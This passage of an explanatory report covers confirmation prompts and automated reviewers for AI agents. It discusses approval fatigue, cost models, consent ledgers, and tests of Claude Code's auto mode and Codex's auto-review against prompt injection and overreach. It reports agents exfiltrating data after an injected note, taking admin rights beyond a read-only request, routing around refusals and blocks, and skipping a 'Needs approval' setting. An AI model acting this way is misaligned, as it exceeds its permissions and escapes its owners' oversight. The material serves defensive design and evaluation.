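> Your answer covers this refund only. If you do not answer by 6 p.m., no money will move.
>
> [Refuse] [Change the amount] [Refund $40.00]

The software should take the amount and the payee from the tool call and the shop's records, not from the agent's description of what it is doing. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the list gave a start date of 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. An attacker could also exploit the description, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that give reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

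The shop has no record of whether the lamp broke, so the prompt attributes the reason for the refund to the customer's email. This keeps the owner from mistaking the claim for something the software has checked.

The last button repeats the amount, which gives the owner one more chance to notice a misplaced decimal point. Cloudscape also advises against preselecting the approve button, since a stray press of Enter could then send the money.

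### How people learn to click through

Habituation is the decline in a person's response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Researchers studied it in computer warnings long before anyone had to approve an agent's actions.

Early Android phones listed the permissions an app requested just before the user installed it. The user had to accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), reported a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25 more. In both, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that the permissions existed. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions allowed.

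But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail an occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect others by writing reviews of suspicious apps. A shop owner can't rely on such reviews, because nobody else sees the prompt.

Browser warnings studied a year later had much better results. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. They clicked through about a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a website's identity, and 70.2% of Chrome's.

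The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right. SSL warnings often appeared for harmless sites with faulty settings, so users had more reason to think they could ignore them. An agent's prompts resemble the SSL warnings because nearly all the prompts concern harmless actions.

Several differences between the browsers could explain the gap in SSL warnings. Firefox stored a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit, which may have made users pay less attention. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites when their certificates were faulty, so its users saw fewer of the warnings they were most likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

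The time people took also suggests fatigue. Of the Chrome users who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left the site took 3.5 seconds to decide. People clicked through the most common type of error fastest. They opened Chrome's explanation for only 1.6% of warnings, and nobody in the data opened Firefox's technical details. If a designer puts the payee and amount in an expandable section, most owners will probably never see them.

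Technical skill didn't seem to help. In Firefox, Linux users clicked through 58.7% of SSL warnings, compared with 32.5% for Windows users. The Linux users may have been better at recognising false alarms, but these figures are no reason to assume that programmers will read an agent's prompts more carefully than other people.

Researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania later redesigned the SSL warning to steer people visually towards the safe choice. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that many more people took the advice, although few understood the danger. This approach works when the software can determine which answer is safer, but for a refund it usually can't, which is why it has to prompt the user.

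Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, also learned to continue past alerts, with much graver consequences. Between 1985 and 1987, software faults caused the machine to give several patients massive overdoses. *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) describes how operators saw the message "Malfunction 54", which they couldn't interpret. Minor faults had interrupted treatment so often that the operators continued and gave another dose. Software faults caused the first overdose, but habituation removed a chance to prevent the second. The message didn't indicate the dose or the danger, so the operators had little reason to treat this fault differently from the others.

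### What a 97% approval rate proves

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. But they reject 39% of plans, which outline the work Claude proposes to do.

Many users may well approve by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but the rate alone is not enough to establish this. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Users who refuse 3% refuse more often than the perfect reviewer would, but this only helps if the harmful action is among those they refuse.

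The figure for plans is also inconclusive. A programmer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the wrong database or a missing feature. Still, 39% is hard to explain unless people read at least some of the plans. Users also see a plan while they are thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes approval fatigue partly to users having to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe.

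To measure whether people pay attention to confirmation prompts, researchers have to plant a dangerous action and see who refuses it. When Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% caught it. Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published to support replacing prompts with its automated reviewer. According to its usage data, people also avoid prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

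### How practitioners say they decide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how software practitioners describe their own habits. The researchers interviewed 18 people who use agents at work, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at only one part of the request, such as the name of the file or the command. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

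About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access than other kinds, while 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. More than half would never give an agent administrator rights.

Reversibility also matters to them. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable, and preferred to carry out any justified deletion personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing in the prompt whether and how the user can undo an action. The shop's deletion prompt could include, for example, "Last complete backup: Sunday, 2 a.m."

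These are self-reports, mostly from people recruited through professional contacts and online communities. A third of respondents admitted becoming less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people tend to overstate their own diligence. One interviewee stopped paying attention after seeing many similar requests, and another described skipping review entirely with three hours left before a deadline.

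Software that learns from past answers could mistake this fatigue for a preference. If the owner has approved 30 refunds in a row without reading them, those approvals are poor evidence that the owner wants the agent to issue the next one without asking. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against automatically turning repeated approvals into standing permissions.

### When asking pays

A prompt is worth showing if it prevents more expected harm than it costs:

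chance of error × chance the person catches it × loss > cost of asking

Suppose that one call in 1,000 is wrong, that a wrong call would cost $10,000, and that answering a prompt costs $0.50, or 36 seconds of someone's time at $50 an hour. These numbers are illustrative. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, the prompt prevents an average loss of:

0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $1.36

The prompt's benefit exceeds its cost by $0.86. If the catch rate drops to 5%, about the level Anthropic measured after 50 or more prompts in a session, the benefit falls to $0.50 and the owner breaks even.

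The result is very different for a small refund. If the call is for $40, the shop can lose at most about $40, and the prompt prevents about half a cent of expected loss. A $4,000 call could lose the shop 100 times as much, and it is also more likely to be wrong because the shop hardly ever makes such a refund. If one such call in 20 is wrong, asking is worth about $27. The trigger should therefore depend on the amount and how unusual it is, as well as on which tool the agent uses.

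Each prompt also makes the others less effective, an effect the formula leaves out. Suppose the owner's catch rate starts at 17%, roughly what Anthropic measured early in a session, and 50 prompts about trivial refunds lower it to 5%. Answering them costs $25, and the prompt that guards against the $10,000 mistake falls in value from $1.70 to $0.50. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. The second has more oversight but can still have the worse outcome. This conclusion comes from a model of human attention, not a study of people, so it doesn't give the owner a safe number of prompts.

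The calculation should also include harm to others. If an email exposes the addresses of 2,000 customers, the shop's legal and postal bills may be only a small part of the loss. An owner who counts only those bills will have the agent ask for confirmation too rarely.

### Approving plans and checkpoints

Fewer prompts can still catch many mistakes if the prompts are well timed. Zhou and colleagues looked for the timing that would let a user complete a task correctly in the least time. In their preliminary study, people who found a wrong result typically went back to the start of the agent's record, looked for the first mistake, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the later steps. The longer the agent had worked unchecked, the longer this took.

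Even a fairly reliable agent needs some checking over a long task. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The model of Zhou and colleagues weighs the time for an extra check against the time it could save later. In simplified form, the expected time from one checkpoint is:

expected time = time to check + (chance of no error × time to finish) + (chance of an error × time to find it, fix it, redo the affected steps and finish)

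The full version calculates the last part separately for each step where the first error could occur. A program then works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the checkpoints with the lowest total. In one five-step example, the first two steps each had a 70% chance of success and the later ones had 85% to 90%. Once step 1 was confirmed correct, the program placed checks after steps 2 and 3, then let the agent run to the end.

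Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

Most of the time saved came from early errors, where the checks cut total time by about 29%. The checks made almost no difference for errors in the middle and added 4.5% to the total time for late ones. People also spent 38% less time on each check, because they had to consider only the steps since the last one.

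The schedule saves time, but it doesn't necessarily prevent harm. It is based on the assumptions that a person who checks a step will recognise any error and that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. The first assumption was wrong in five of the 40 trials in the preliminary study, where people overlooked an existing mistake. The second is wrong if the shop's agent emails 2,000 customers, because the emails can't be unsent. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

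Their finding about early mistakes also supports asking people to approve a plan before work begins. If the owner asks for an email about delivery times and the agent plans to send it to everyone who has ever bought a lamp, the owner can correct the recipient list before the agent writes the email. Approving one plan might also replace a dozen prompts about individual steps.

A plan can't show details the agent hasn't discovered yet. An owner might approve "Refund customers whose lamps arrived broken" without knowing that there are 300 complaints. The owner could instead approve the plan with limits, such as 20 refunds and $1,000 in total, and the software would prompt the owner again only if the agent reached a limit or tried to act outside the plan. The final email would still need its own prompt, because the owner can't review its text and recipients until the agent has prepared them.

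### Harm assembled from permitted steps

Sometimes no single step in a harmful action looks wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient and allowed the email tool, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the prompt shows that the file contains raw invoice rows instead of just the totals.

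*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorisation failure. It presents a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and states the combined effect. In this case, the prompt would say that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind each claim.

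The information comes from a separate monitor that records the agent's tool calls and their effects. When the agent creates a file from others, the new file keeps a record of all their sources, similar to the labels in FIDES, except that here a person reads the result. The monitor also has to consider how the agent derived the file, because even a legitimate file of totals comes from the raw rows. It reports each action as allowed, in violation or unknown, so that missing evidence isn't treated as evidence of safety.

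Hossain and colleagues tested the design by dividing 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six harmless requests and six harmful ones.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
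| Also the original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged as a Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of how those facts were arranged, and the evidence for that effect is weak. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both, with seven harmful approvals out of 30 each. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

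Better prompts take longer to read and can also lead people to refuse more harmless requests. People refused 14.2% of the harmless requests with the ledger, compared with 8.3% with the shortest prompt. If a wrongly refused refund costs the shop $5 in delay and apology, a 14.2% refusal rate adds about $0.71 to the average cost of asking. That would reduce the $0.86 gain in the earlier example to $0.15.

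The catch rates may also be higher than they would be in everyday work. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so participants soon had reason to look for harmful ones. An owner who sees one harmful request in 1,000 would probably catch a smaller share of them.

The monitor prevented more harm when it blocked actions itself. In tests with two small language models, it reduced the number of attacks in which the agent carried out harmful actions from 52 to six out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to seven for the other. The number of legitimate tasks completed, also out of 120, fell from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106. These results depend on complete records. When part of the record was missing, the monitor identified 64% of the cumulative violations instead of 86%, and blocking every unknown action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest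 sending unknown cases to a person with an explanation of what is missing, which would reserve the person's attention for cases the software can't settle.

### Binding an answer to its content

An approval protects the owner only if the software carries out the action the owner saw. Suppose the owner approves a $40 refund to Maria Lopez, and the agent changes the amount to $400 before the refund is issued. If the software has recorded only that the owner approved "the refund", the larger payment goes through.

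The ledger's enforcement software prevents this by tying each approval to the arguments the person reviewed. The shop could do the same by storing a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments with the owner's answer. Just before the call runs, the software calculates the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints differ, it discards the approval and asks the owner again.

This is easy for a typed refund tool. For a shell command, the fingerprint would also have to cover the script it runs and any other files the script uses, because the agent can edit them. Even then, the effect could depend on data that changes between the approval and the payment, such as an earlier refund that the provider has only just recorded.

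European payment law has required a similar link since 2019. Under the rules that supplement the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer who authorises an online payment normally has to see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee. Banks call this dynamic linking. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees. The rules protect people making payments, so they may not apply to a shop's refunds, but the batch rule would suit the recall of 100 lamps. The owner could approve one list of customers and one total, and the agent couldn't add a name afterwards.

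Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, extends this approach to purchases by agents. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A user who is present can sign a mandate for a specific basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later can sign one that sets conditions, such as the product and a maximum price. Changing either kind of mandate invalidates the signature.

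The first kind of mandate protects the user like a confirmation prompt, because the user has seen the exact purchase. The second protects the user more like a permission rule, because the agent still chooses among the purchases that meet the conditions. A signature proves what the user authorised, but not that the user read or understood it.

A prompt should also make clear what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the original refusal. For the shop, "Refuse" might mean "use a different card" or "give this customer no money at all". If those lead to different actions, the prompt should offer them as separate answers, and the software should enforce the second across refunds, store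 credit and any other means of payment.

### Typed confirmation and second approvers

For an irreversible action on a single named resource, such as one database, Cloudscape recommends requiring the person to type a confirmation phrase before the "Allow" button works. If the action affects several resources, it recommends listing them in a warning instead.

Making a prompt harder to confirm doesn't guarantee that people will think more about it. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past an SSL warning, but 84% of those who made the first two also made the third, so Akhawe and Felt concluded that people weren't making their decision at the last click. Typing the word "delete" could become just as automatic. For the shop's old orders, asking the owner to type the number of records, 10,000, would make more sense, because someone who expected to delete 200 would have to notice the difference.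 The owner also shouldn't have to do this more than a few times a year.

A second approver could help with the largest actions. If two people each had a 13.6% chance of catching a mistake and judged independently, the chance that at least one would catch it is:

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

In the $10,000 example, a second person would prevent a further $1.18 of expected loss at an added cost of $0.50. But people who know that a colleague will check, or already has, may check less carefully, so the bookkeeper should see the order and the complaint before seeing the owner's answer.

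Requiring two approvers also protects against a dishonest or compromised first approver, which a better prompt cannot do. If an employee colludes with a fraudulent customer, a clear display of the payee and amount won't stop the refund. For this to work, the software has to require separate accounts and prevent the agent from using either one. The shop might reserve the procedure for refunds above $1,000 and deletions without a backup, where the delay of a second approval is minor compared with the possible loss.

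## Automated review in place of a human answer

If people approve nearly every prompt, a model might review actions better than they do. Claude Code and Codex both offer an automated reviewer, but they differ in which actions they send for review and in what the reviewer can read.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's version of automated review is called auto mode. Suppose the shop's agent runs in Claude Code and the owner asks it to refund Maria Lopez for her broken lamp. The agent opens her complaint, which the shop has saved as a file, and adds a line to a refund log in the project folder. It then calls `refund_payment` to refund $40 on order 1182.

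In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, an automated reviewer checks only some of an agent's actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review, as do calls that match the user's own narrow "allow" rules. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and calls to outside services such as a payment provider.

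The owner's other permission rules still apply in auto mode. A "deny" rule blocks the refund, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

If no rule settles the matter, the reviewer receives the owner's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software first removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer, and the tools' results, because an attacker's text would arrive there. The reviewer therefore can't check where a detail came from. It can confirm that the owner asked for a refund to Maria Lopez, but it never receives the complaint, which is the only thing linking her to order 1182.

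Anthropic accepted this drawback after testing the alternatives. The reviewer caught less overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. It checks the call against a list of things to block, then against a list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to suspicious results before the agent reads them.

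The default block list mostly covers programming actions, such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. A newer entry, which would also help the shop, has the reviewer block messages containing sensitive details unless the user authorised sending those details to that recipient. The owner could add rules about refunds and mailings.

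### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In a scripted run, where nobody can answer prompts, it ends the process instead.

In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the call because of the mismatch. Users can normally authorise an action by asking for it explicitly, but Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets outside. Anyone who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

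### Codex reviews at the edge of the sandbox

Codex's agent works freely inside its sandbox. Auto-review considers only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as requests to open a blocked network connection or edit files outside the permitted folders. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
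|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Read-only tools, narrowly allowed calls and edits in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox and existing rules already permit |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
| After a refusal | The agent looks for a safer path | The agent looks for a safer path or asks the user |
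| When it stops trying | After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

Codex's reviewer reads tool results and can occasionally look things up, so it could open the complaint and confirm that Maria Lopez placed order 1182. But it would then also read anything an attacker had written there.

In Codex, the user can overrule the reviewer's refusal, but unlike clicking "always allow", this covers only one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but may still refuse if the policy forbids users to override that kind of decision.

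*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

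A model reviewer's 99% approval rate is as hard to interpret as the 97% rate for people. OpenAI's tests on synthetic dangerous cases are more useful. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the overreach cases and 99.3% of the prompt injections that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

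Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review can't guarantee security. They don't claim that it would stop a model that was deliberately hiding its aims, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Which mode a session starts in

Auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late September, Enterprise customers and people using an API key still started in manual mode. Version 2.1.283 changed that, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

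Auto mode is also becoming the default outside programming. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Enterprise administrators will get an email before their organisations switch. Codex's auto-review was off by default when Michael and Roesner examined it in May and June.

Users can change the mode at any time, which makes mode errors possible. In a terminal, they press Shift+Tab to step through the available modes, so the effect of the key depends on the current mode. If a user has enabled both auto mode and the mode that skips permission checks, the key passes through the unchecked mode on the way to auto mode. The status bar names the active mode, but users must look at it to notice that they are in the wrong one.

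Before version 2.1.202, the mobile app could display the wrong mode for a session, which could mislead people supervising it from the app. Only the label was wrong, and the prompts still followed the session's actual mode.

Some prompts for shell commands have a button that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. A user who means to approve one command can end up handing over most later approval decisions too. Claude Code guards against some unwanted switches. The agent can't change the mode when a user asks it to in the chat, and a downloaded project can't turn on auto mode through its own settings files.

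### The same dangerous commands, judged by people and by the reviewer

The 1,053 testers who caught only 13.6% of planted commands were part of a comparison with auto mode, which judged the same commands. Anthropic had hired them through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and approving the prompt ran nothing harmful.

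The testers stopped 143 of the commands, and the reviewer stopped 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both stopped the same 137 commands.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
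| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The reviewer, the person, or both stopped 943 commands (89.6%). Adding the person's answer raises the reviewer's catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points. If people and the reviewer had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses, not six. The commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

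Take the earlier example, in which one call in 1,000 would lose $10,000. With the reviewer already in place, a person who performed like these testers would prevent an average loss of about six cents per prompt:

0.001 × (6 ÷ 1,053) × $10,000 ≈ $0.06

That isn't worth the $0.50 cost of asking. But for a $4,000 refund with a one-in-20 chance of being wrong, the same calculation gives a benefit of $1.14, so the owner should still see a prompt. The benefit could well be larger for an owner who gets only one or two prompts a week, since the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% over a long session, while the reviewer's stayed flat.

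The experiment is good evidence that tired people are poor reviewers of shell commands, but weaker evidence about how well a shop owner would review actions involving their own money. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it didn't report how many harmless commands from the same sessions the automated reviewer would have blocked, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

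Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who turns off auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set the automated reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Both customers keep some decisions for themselves, even though Anthropic chose to feature them and they are therefore more likely than most to be happy with the product.

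### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

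Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level Anthropic examined.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, which could explain part of the gap. Anthropic's March post had told users that auto mode did not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed this advice would have used manual approval for their riskiest work, where a mistake is more likely to reach a severity of 7. On the other hand, auto mode encourages longer sessions, which give an agent more chances to do harm. The published percentages don't adjust for either effect, and because they cover only flagged sessions, they can't show how common such harm is overall.

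### Most blocks can be false alarms

An automated reviewer can miss dangerous calls or block harmless ones. In its March post, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for the shop, but it is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might have treated a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

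A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but harmless calls vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If p is the share of calls that are dangerous, the share of blocks that are false alarms is:

0.004 × (1 − p) ÷ [0.004 × (1 − p) + 0.83 × p]

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 100 are dangerous. The reviewer blocks 83 of the dangerous calls and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks are false alarms. The next table shows how this fraction changes with the share of calls that are dangerous.

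| Dangerous calls per 100,000 | Dangerous calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 98% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 32% |

This is why it matters that the agent responds to a block first. A false alarm then usually requires only one retry. If every block went to the owner instead, the owner would soon learn that most were mistakes and start overriding them, as browser users did with SSL warnings.

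Blocks are hard to interpret without knowing how many were correct. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions contained one, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The same figure could also mean that the reviewer blocks acceptable actions too often.

If 0.4% of harmless calls are wrongly blocked, these false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 blocks per session after about 5,000 harmless calls. Claude Code would then hand approvals back to a person who may not have looked at the session for hours.

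### When the request is ambiguous

The reviewer did far worse when the user's request left room for interpretation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in operating software and servers. The user's aim was always clear, but the request was vague about which resources to touch, how much damage was possible or how risky the work was. The researchers had a reference answer for each of the 253 actions that changed something.

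Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which skip review. Among the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, it let through 70.3% of the ones it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the ones it should have allowed.

Auto mode did worst on tasks that involved cleaning up leftover resources, where it missed 92.9%. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent edited the files that recorded the system's state, and nothing reviewed those edits. Zup's developers had found a similar gap in their block on deleting files.

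Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. They also tested an early version, and Anthropic has since added block rules and given the reviewer more context, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. Still, people often give ambiguous instructions. If the shop owner writes "Clear out the old records", the reviewer can't supply the missing cut-off date either.

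The owner's wording matters so much because the reviewer treats it as the main evidence of consent. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much access various defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when they put the instruction in the user's own message. Anthropic largely intended this, but it suggests that the reviewer would do little to protect an owner who typed $4,000 instead of $40, a mistake that a cap on refunds would catch.

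*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a newer benchmark, isolates the question of consent by keeping the operation the same and changing only the evidence that somebody authorised it, such as the scope of a grant or the person who issued it. A reviewer therefore can't do well just by recognising dangerous commands.

### Deliberate attacks

Prompt injection is a harder test because an attacker can look for whatever the reviewer misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks over two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

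Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review. Most of this difference came from the underlying models, not the reviewers. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's reviewer therefore prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while Claude Code's reviewer had very few to prevent. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review after the test.

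Attacks can still succeed despite a perfect score on 72 scenarios. In August 2026, an outside researcher reported several successful attacks on auto mode, in small samples, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The article recommends relying on operating-system isolation and control of outgoing network traffic to contain an attack. The shop would still need its separate payment key and refund cap, whichever reviewer it used.

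### A setting that says "Needs approval"

Users don't always know when a model is making the decisions, as they do when they turn on auto mode or auto-review. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They granted each agent a few permissions, if it offered any, gave it tasks under each setting, and checked whether it respected the settings.

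The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. Asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

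A draft does little harm, and the researchers didn't report that Claude sent an email this way. The problem was the label, which described one fixed effect when the software had two. Nothing on the control showed the difference, as with the go-around buttons at Munich. A user who wanted to be asked every time had no way to arrange this, and could only block the tool or disconnect it.

Codex had a visible setting for its reviewer, but users couldn't turn it on for only some tools. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users for every action that needed permission, and they couldn't approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely.

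A product can avoid the chatbot's fault by offering separate settings for "Ask me every time" and "Let the reviewer decide", and by recording which calls the reviewer approved. Claude Code nearly does this, since an "ask" rule still produces a prompt in auto mode. Anthropic describes using such rules as a human checkpoint before the agent publishes code. The shop could require a prompt for large refunds, mailings and deletions, and leave the rest to the reviewer.

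### Predicting the user's own answer

An automated reviewer could also try to predict what the particular user would say, instead of judging whether an action is dangerous. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this for one kind of decision, whether an agent may share a piece of personal data with a tool. They gave 205 people in the United States scenarios such as sharing a passport number to book a flight. Participants could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or ask the agent to check again next time.

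The researchers then built a two-part predictor. A language model received a user's past answers and some background, such as age group and attitude to privacy. A second program found people who had answered similarly and, when it was confident enough, passed on their decisions. Together, they predicted 85.1% of answers correctly.

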